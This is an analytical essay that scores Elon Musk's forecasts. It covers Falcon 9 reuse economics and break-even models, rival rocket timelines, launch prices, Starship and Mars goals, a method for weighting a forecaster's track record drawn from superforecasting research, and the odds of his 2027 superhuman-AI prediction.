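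SpaceX has since made landings routine. By early 2026, boosters had landed in 586 of 599 attempts, or 98%, according to *List of Falcon 9 first-stage boosters*. AIAA's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Sets Reuse Record With 37th Flight* (2026) reported that booster B1067 completed its 37th flight in August 2026. The most-flown Shuttle orbiter, Discovery, made 39 flights in 27 years. This comparison needs care, as Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) notes. Discovery carried people and had to survive re-entry from orbit, while a Falcon 9 booster separates within a few minutes, at well below orbital speed.

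### How many flights does it take to break even?

In 2015 George Sowers of United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, calculated that a booster would have to fly about ten times before reuse saved money. ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, repeated the figure in April 2020, saying it was a fleet-wide average and that nobody had come close to it. Musk replied that August that SpaceX roughly broke even after two flights and was definitely ahead after three.

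A simple model shows why they disagreed. Suppose a rocket that flies once costs 1 unit. The booster accounts for a share *b* of this, and recovering and refurbishing it adds *r* to each flight. Saving fuel for the landing reduces the rocket's payload by a fraction *L*. If each booster flies *n* times, reuse lowers the cost per kilogram when:

*b* ÷ *n* + (1 − *b*) + *r* < 1 − *L*

which means that *n* must be greater than *b* ÷ (*b* − *r* − *L*).

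In 2018 Musk said the booster made up about 60% of Falcon 9's cost. In his 2020 reply, he put the payload capacity lost to reuse at less than 40% and the cost of recovery and refurbishment at less than 10%.

| Case | Payload lost | Recovery and refurbishment | Flights to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's upper limits | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Slightly dearer refurbishment | 40% | 14% | 10 |
| Payload loss on heavy Starlink launches | 24% | 10% | 2.3 |
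| A satellite light enough to fit anyway | 0% | 10% | 1.2 |

Musk's upper limits therefore imply six flights, not two. He seems to have left out the new upper stage that every launch needs. But the actual payload loss is smaller than his limit. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed for its stock market listing, gives Falcon 9's capacity as about 23 tonnes. The company's heaviest Starlink launches carry about 17.5 tonnes and still land the booster. At that 24% loss, reuse pays from the third flight, much as Musk said.

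ULA's figure wasn't absurd either. Raising refurbishment costs from 10% to 14% moves the break-even point from six flights to ten, and at 20%, reuse would never break even. Sowers also counted a cost that this model leaves out. When a factory makes fewer boosters, each one costs more because it carries a larger share of the factory's fixed costs.

Bruno's emphasis on the fleet average matters too, because boosters that crash bring it down. If a booster survives each flight with probability *p*, it will make 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) flights on average. An average of ten requires a 90% survival rate, which nobody had achieved in 2015. At SpaceX's 98%, boosters could average about 46 flights before an accident. The 586 landings average about 11 for each of the 53 boosters that SpaceX has reused, although the total includes landings by some boosters that never flew again. SpaceX has therefore roughly reached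 even ULA's threshold.

The number of launches may matter most. Musk said in 2017 that developing reuse had cost about $1 billion, which is less than $2 million per landing when spread over 586 landings. A company launching ten times a year for a decade would have to recover $10 million per launch to cover the same cost. ULA could therefore have judged its own business correctly while misjudging SpaceX's.

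Nobody outside these companies can check the costs, so a strict scorer should leave ULA's ten-flight estimate unresolved. If Bruno was suggesting that boosters were unlikely to last ten flights, he was proven wrong within 13 months.

### Scoring the sceptics and rivals

Richard Bowles, who ran Arianespace's Singapore office, told a conference in 2013 that SpaceX "primarily seems to be selling a dream". He described both reusability and launches costing $5 million or $15 million as dreams. He was wrong about reusability, which is usually the only part that people who quote him as a failed sceptic remember. He has been right about the prices, since no customer can buy a Falcon 9 launch for anything like $15 million.

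Alain Charmeau, then head of Arianespace's parent company, ArianeGroup, made a better argument to Der Spiegel in 2018. He said that if Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, the factory would build one rocket a year and otherwise stand idle. Mathematica had made the same point about flight rates much earlier, and it was reasonable for Europe.

SpaceX got around the problem by becoming its own biggest customer. Of the 67 Falcon launches in 2026 up to early June, 54 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service, according to 快科技's *35次！SpaceX猎鹰9号火箭复用新纪录* (2026). Kistler and Rotary had also counted on satellite fleets, but other companies controlled those fleets and cancelled them. A critic who looked only at the demand in 2013 would have missed the demand from Starlink, though it was hard to foresee.

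Peter Beck, the founder of Rocket Lab, handled his mistake better than most. He used to insist that his company would not reuse its small Electron rocket and promised to eat his hat if it did. In August 2019 he announced that Rocket Lab would try to reuse it, and in 2021 he ate some of a hat on video. His original doubts had some merit, because a small rocket has little payload capacity to spare. Rocket Lab has recovered several Electron boosters from the sea and flown a used engine, but by the end of 2025 it had not flown a whole booster twice.

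In 2015, ULA said it planned a cheaper kind of reuse, recovering only the engines of its new Vulcan rocket, possibly from 2024. It recovered none in 2024. Vulcan was also late, as new rockets usually are.

| Rocket | Announced | First flight promised for | First flight | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 2.5 |
| Ariane 6 (ArianeGroup) | December 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | 1.6 |
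| Vulcan (ULA) | April 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | 1.9 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | September 2016 | 2020 | January 2025 | 1.9 |

These four rockets are too few for a firm comparison, but they give a useful baseline. A forecaster who expected any new rocket to take twice as long as promised would have done quite well. SpaceX was later than the others relative to its promise, and New Space Economy's median slip factor of about 3 for SpaceX projects is consistent with this.

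Rivals have also begun to copy SpaceX. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, landed a New Glenn booster in November 2025. It had landed a smaller rocket, New Shepard, a month before SpaceX's first success in 2015, but New Shepard doesn't reach orbit. The Chinese company LandSpace reached orbit with its Zhuque-3 in December 2025, although the booster crashed during its landing attempt.

SpaceX claimed in its 2026 prospectus that its first landing had given it "at least a 10-year lead over the industry". The lead was about five weeks short of ten years, measured by when a rival landed an orbital booster.

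### Did prices fall?

In 2011 Musk said that reusing rockets like aircraft could cut the cost of reaching space by as much as a factor of 100. In March 2016 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that reusing the booster could lower prices by about 30%. Falcon 9's list price was then $61.2 million, so a 30% cut would have brought it to about $43 million.

The list price was $61.2 million in 2016, or about $84 million in 2026 dollars. By 2026 it was $74 million, a real drop of about 12%. Shotwell set no deadline for her forecast, but ten years later customers have received less than half of the discount she predicted.

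Per-kilogram figures make the fall in price look larger. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, commercial customers pay $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram on Falcon 9. The lower figure appears to come from dividing an old price, $62 million, by the 22.8 tonnes the rocket can carry if SpaceX discards the booster. At $74 million for 17.5 tonnes, the price is about $4,200 per kilogram.

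That is still far below the Shuttle's cost of roughly $54,500 per kilogram. But most of the difference predates reuse, since Falcon 9 was already cheap when SpaceX still discarded every booster. In its prospectus, SpaceX also contrasts its costs with launches that "historically cost billions". That description fits the Shuttle at best, and satellite operators had never paid anything close to billions for a launch.

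SpaceX's costs have probably fallen much more than its prices. The company doesn't publish its costs, but the blog Live in the Future cites outside estimates of $15 million and $28 million per launch. These match figures that Musk and another SpaceX manager gave in 2020, so the estimates may not be independent of the company.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reported that the launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money. The operating loss of $657 million includes spending on Starship. SpaceX also records no revenue when it launches its own Starlink satellites, as it did in 122 of its 170 launches that year. The loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether reusing Falcon 9 is profitable.

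SpaceX's behaviour is better evidence. It bears the full cost of a Starlink launch and could use a new booster whenever that was cheaper, but it keeps flying old ones. By June 2026, seven of them had each flown more than the 25 times SpaceX had planned for. The company would be unlikely to reuse boosters more than a hundred times a year if doing so cost more than using new ones.

The model also shows that reusing only the booster could not cut launch costs by Musk's factor of 100. If a booster flies 25 times, a launch costs about 52% as much as it would on a rocket that flies once. Even if the booster were free and needed no refurbishment, the other 40% of the cost would remain, so costs could fall by a factor of 2.5 at most. A factor of 100 requires a fully reusable rocket.

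### Starship and Mars

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to build that rocket. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, after 13 suborbital tests (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). On November 14 the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning upper stage (Boyle, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight but diverted it into the sea after a fuel-system alarm.

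SpaceX has caught Starship boosters three times and flew a used one in May 2025, but it has not yet flown the same upper stage twice. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* that the company planned to use two new vehicles for the next flight, in December. The claim that the whole vehicle can be reused is therefore still open, although it looks much more likely than it did a year ago.

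| Made | Statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | SpaceX wants to try to reach orbit in less than six months | Took seven years |
| Before 2025 | 25 Starship flights in 2025 | Missed, with 5 flights |
| March 2024 | Starship will reach Mars within five years | Open |
| March 2025 | Starship will leave for Mars at the end of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| June 2026 | Starship will start delivering cargo to orbit in the second half of 2026 | Hit |

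Musk made the 2019 statement exactly seven years before Starship reached orbit, which gives a slip factor of 14. This figure is slightly unfair, because SpaceX deliberately kept its early flights just short of orbit. Counting to the first test that came close to orbital speed, in March 2024, lowers the slip factor to 9. "Want to try" also sounds more like a target than a forecast. Even with these allowances, the slip is far worse than any in Falcon 9's record.

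The successful forecast comes from SpaceX's prospectus. It covered only the next few months, and investors could sue over misleading statements, so the company had good reasons to be careful. Readers should probably trust SpaceX's formal filings more than Musk's posts, though one success can't prove that the filings are more reliable.

Starship's cost target is $10 to $100 per kilogram. According to The Next Web, this assumes a vehicle costing about $90 million can fly 100 times. With a payload of 100 tonnes, construction would add $9 per kilogram. At 37 flights, the record for a Falcon booster, it would add about $24, so SpaceX could fall well short of 100 flights and still meet the upper end of its target. The harder part is getting an upper stage through re-entry that many times without expensive repairs, as the Shuttle's history suggests. If SpaceX has to build a new upper stage for each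 launch, the analyst Tim Farrar estimates a cost of up to $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram (*Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1*, 2026).

陈 (2026) reported in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* that The New York Times found Musk had set goals for Mars 19 times. If all 19 were among the 28 or so SpaceX goals that were more than a year late or never met, SpaceX would have met 84% of its other settled goals, compared with 63% overall. The true figure is probably lower than 84%, because some of the Mars dates haven't passed. The figures behind this calculation may also cover all of Musk's companies, since 陈 gives a very similar success rate for the full list of 602.

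Starship will almost certainly miss the 2026 departure for Mars because it would first have to refuel in orbit. Refueling requires at least two ships in space at once, and the only two orbital flights so far were weeks apart. In February 2026, Musk said a city on Mars would take more than 20 years and that SpaceX would settle the Moon first.

Earth and Mars line up for a flight between them about every 26 months. After this winter, SpaceX will have two more chances, around the end of 2028 and in early 2031, to meet the "worst case" date Musk gave in 2011.

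## Using a past record to weigh a new forecast

When Musk says that something will happen "by the end of next year", investors and customers have to decide how far to believe him long before anyone can check. His past record can help, in four steps:

1. Split the new claim into its direction, size, date and who will deliver.
2. Find the founder's hit rate on claims of the same kind.
3. Move that hit rate towards the average for comparable forecasters.
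4. Adjust the result for evidence about the new claim itself.

Splitting the record by type of claim comes first because a founder can be good at one type and bad at another. Musk's early bet on electric cars is a reason to listen when he says a technology will matter, but it is very little help in judging the dates he predicts. The best guide to those is how accurate his other predicted dates have been.

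### Pulling the hit rate towards the average

A short record depends a lot on luck, so an extreme hit rate usually overstates how good or bad the forecaster is. The usual correction is to add some imaginary claims that succeed at the average rate. Suppose that comparable forecasters meet about 30% of their dates, and that this average deserves as much weight as ten real claims. Greenberg and M. counted 7 hits in 43 for Musk, so his corrected rate is:

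(7 + 3) ÷ (43 + 10) = 10 ÷ 53 ≈ 19%

The correction is small for Musk because he has a long record. It matters much more for a founder who has made only two or three predictions.

| Record | Hit rate | After adding 3 hits in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 100% | 42% |
| 0 out of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 7 out of 43 | 16% | 19% |
| 114 out of 325 (the Times's settled goals) | 35% | 35% |

The number of imaginary claims to add depends on how much forecasters' long-run hit rates differ. Adding ten means assuming that about two thirds of forecasters have rates between 16% and 44%. If their rates were closer together, the average would deserve more weight.

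The 30% is also an assumption, since nobody has published hit rates for a fair sample of founders. It is close to the share of psychology students who finished their theses by the date they predicted. The choice makes little difference to Musk's result, which would be 23% if the assumed average were 50%, or if the 30% were given the weight of 40 claims.

How repeated predictions are counted makes more difference. Musk missed all ten self-driving dates in the Hudson Labs sample. Counting them separately gives a corrected rate of 15% (3 ÷ 20), while counting them as one miss gives 27% (3 ÷ 11). The lower figure is probably the better guide to his next self-driving date.

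### Adjusting for the claim itself

The 19% applies to a typical dated claim by Musk, and the new one may be easier or have better evidence behind it. Adjusting for this is simplest with odds. A 19% chance is odds of 10 to 43.

Suppose the founder says that a factory will open by December, and reporters find the machines installed. If installed machines are three times as common among factories that open on time as among those that open late, the odds of an on-time opening triple to 30 to 43, or a 41% chance. If reporters instead find an empty field, which is a quarter as common among factories that open on time as among those that open late, the chance falls to about 5%.

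The founder's confidence shouldn't move the odds much, because he was confident about many of the claims he missed. If a prediction market covers exactly the same claim, it is better to start from the market price and not discount it again for lateness, since the traders also know his record.

### From a deadline to a range of dates

The slip factor, which compares the time something took with the time the founder allowed, can turn a new deadline into a range of dates. The first step is to work out how much time the founder is allowing. "By the end of next year" means almost 24 months if said in January but only about 12 if said in late December.

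Suppose a founder makes the forecast on July 1, 2027, 18 months before its deadline. The percentages in the table come from the Kaplan–Meier estimates for the nine hand-picked Tesla claims, so they only illustrate the method.

| Slip factor | Date | Estimated chance it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of December 2028 | 11% |
| 1.9 | May 2030 | 56% |
| 4.2 | October 2033 | 70% |

The founder in this example has only an 11% chance of being on time but a 70% chance of being right within about six years. The 11% is what matters to a customer who needs the product in 2028. A rival deciding whether to develop a competing product should give more weight to the 70%, because it would be an expensive mistake to assume that the founder's product will probably never arrive just because it will probably be late.

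But forecasters can also use lateness as a permanent excuse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes an "off-on-timing" defence, in which forecasters who were wrong say that the event will happen eventually. To prevent this, a scorer can set a cutoff in advance, such as a slip factor of 4, beyond which the claim counts as wrong rather than late.

### Does forecasting skill last?

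Using a past record makes sense only if forecasters who did well before tend to do well again. The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues put the top 2% of their first-year forecasters, 60 people, in five teams for the second year. If these "superforecasters" had only been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average, but the researchers found no sign of this.

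The table gives average Brier scores from the second year. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, not 0.25.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

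The superforecasters did better in their first week than untrained individuals did in their last. Some of this advantage came from how they worked in the second year, when they shared information with other excellent forecasters and made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. So although a group of top forecasters can stay on top under good conditions, we can't tell from this result how well each of them would have done alone.

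Later research also suggests that the skill lasts. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters stayed ahead for three years in a row. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) concludes that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

Schuler and colleagues analysed 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions and found that people can improve their ordinary Brier scores by waiting until more information is available. When the researchers gave later errors more weight, training and teamwork no longer clearly helped. A founder who announces a launch date a month ahead has the same information advantage over one who announces it three years ahead.

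Forecasters can also be well calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Overconfidence averaged only 3%, and 1% among people who had training and worked in teams. But Mellers and colleagues found that when forecasters in the first two years said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

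### Does it carry over to other subjects?

Musk's admirers often assume that someone who was right about cars and rockets will be right about other technologies. The tournament gives this assumption some support, because its questions ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also supports it, reporting that a one-hour test accounts for 75% of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide range of events.

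The evidence is weaker for long-range questions about science and technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a survey about the effects of development projects two to nine years later, in which superforecasters gave better ranges than academics. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters only matched the experts. The institute asked 169 people in 2022 about subjects including AI, climate and pandemics, and scored the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public but underestimated progress in AI.

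*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. Nearly all the tournament questions were about politics and economics, so the results don't contradict this. Someone who answered many of those questions well might still be poor at predicting engineering.

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Moore and colleagues note that people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise in the subject.

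### People forecasting their own projects

Founders work under very different conditions from tournament forecasters. IARPA chose the tournament's questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. The volunteers could not affect the outcomes, received scores regularly and had no shares to sell. A founder chooses what to predict, often looks years ahead, can affect the outcome and benefits from being believed.

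Moore and colleagues list training, practice, incentives for accuracy, and clear, prompt feedback as conditions that reduce overconfidence. Founders usually lack most of these. A founder who makes a five-year forecast waits five years for feedback, and may have used the forecast to raise a lot of money by then.

The tournaments therefore show that forecasting skill can last, but not that a founder's famous success is a sign of such skill. It is safer to assume that a founder's lateness will last, because of the planning fallacy. Musk has been late with cars, software and rockets, which is a good reason to doubt the next date he gives. His success with rockets should add only a little to our confidence in his forecasts about AI.

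### Musk's AI forecasts

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, treats Musk's August 2026 forecast of superhuman AI as Musk's April 2024 forecast with the date "quietly" pushed back by two years.

The full list of dates is less consistent. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) and Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* report two other dates.

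| Said | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence | Most likely by 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| March 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | In roughly three years |
| August 2026 | AI that is superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI that outperforms people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |

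Musk's forecasts are not exactly the same claim, but the dates he predicted moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. His oldest forecast may turn out to be the most accurate.

Marcus has offered to bet against several of Musk's forecasts. In Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa challenged the 2029 forecast. Marcus offered $1 million against the 2024 forecast, and in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he told Musk that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In 2026 Marcus offered another $1 million against the new date. He says Musk answered neither million-dollar offer.

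Musk's silence in response to Marcus's offers to bet is weak evidence that he doubted his forecasts, because a million dollars means little to him and he ignores most people who challenge him online. The offers are better evidence of Marcus's confidence, since he was willing to lose a lot of money if he was wrong. Marcus would have won the bet about 2025. The bet he offered in 2022 would still be open, and it looks much riskier for him now than it did then.

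### What AI has done since

AI progressed rapidly in 2025 but was not smarter than every person by the end of the year. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was exactly the cutoff for a gold medal, so every student who won gold did at least as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's forecast as a miss.

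The results of November 2026 were far more impressive. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a computer verified the proof. In the same ten days, AI systems helped to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and a 16-year-old solved several conjectures with AI on her laptop. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

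Musk's AI forecasts can look like a repeat of his self-driving forecasts. He missed the 2025 date and named a later one, then loosened that to "2027 or 2028" within a month. His reasoning was also similar. In 2024 he based his forecast on the growth of AI hardware, which he thought was increasing at least tenfold a year, much as Tesla told regulators that he was extrapolating its self-driving software's rate of improvement.

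But the same events also support Musk on direction. If AI passes his 2024 test at the end of 2027, the slip factor will be about 2.2, which is typical for Musk and for new rockets. Many forecasters with better records expected too little progress, and anyone who had replaced Musk's view in 2022 with that of the superforecasters or the experts would have made the same mistake.

Both readings are right, because one concerns his dates and the other his direction. He deserves only modest credit for the direction, since many others predicted the same one. AI Forecast Ledger also lists Kurzweil, who expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 expected human-level AI in five to ten years.

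Marcus's scepticism needs the same scrutiny. In early September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024, some of which only exceptional people could meet. He also pointed out that models still make things up. He wrote this more than two months before the Riemann proof, so his count may need updating.

### The chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027

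Musk's August 2026 forecast gives a size ("anything digital", "superhuman") and a date, but it doesn't require his own company to deliver. His record on Tesla and SpaceX is therefore not the closest match. Removing those claims and others about cars from Greenberg and M.'s 43 leaves 3 hits in 16, and adding 3 in 10 gives:

(3 + 3) ÷ (16 + 10) = 6 ÷ 26 ≈ 23%

These 16 claims cover mixed subjects, including COVID and Chinese property, so this is only a rough starting point. The few settled AI forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger had a similar hit rate in August 2026, one out of five. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which may be less accurate than average.

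The November results are a good reason to raise the estimate. If we think such results are twice as likely if Musk's forecast will come true on time as if it won't, the chance rises from 23% to about 38%. His wording is a reason to lower it, because he said "anything", so a single digital task that people still do better would make the forecast false. Halving the odds for that brings the estimate back to 23%. Both adjustments are guesses, and a reasonable person could end up at 10% or 40%.

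*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That is an easier test than Musk's, so 23% for his version may be a little high unless the November results made it much more likely.

The forecast is much more likely to come true a few years late than on time. Musk allowed 16 months, so a slip factor of 2 would move the date to about May 2029, and a factor of 3 to August 2030. The low odds for 2027 are therefore little comfort to someone choosing a career in accounting. This forecast is more uncertain than one about a Tesla product, because AI might stall at some tasks or governments might restrict it. On the other hand, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, thinks intelligence is no longer the obstacle. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told followers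 that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

Anyone who plans to score the forecast should write the test now. Free Press Journal cites a summary of Musk's exchange that lists nine fields, including coding, legal work, accounting and customer support. A scorer could choose several tasks in each field, name the human experts AI has to beat, and have people with no stake in the answer judge the results. Musk can't be the judge, because after the Riemann proof he declared that superintelligence was already here, 13 months before his own deadline, as Walla's *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* reported.
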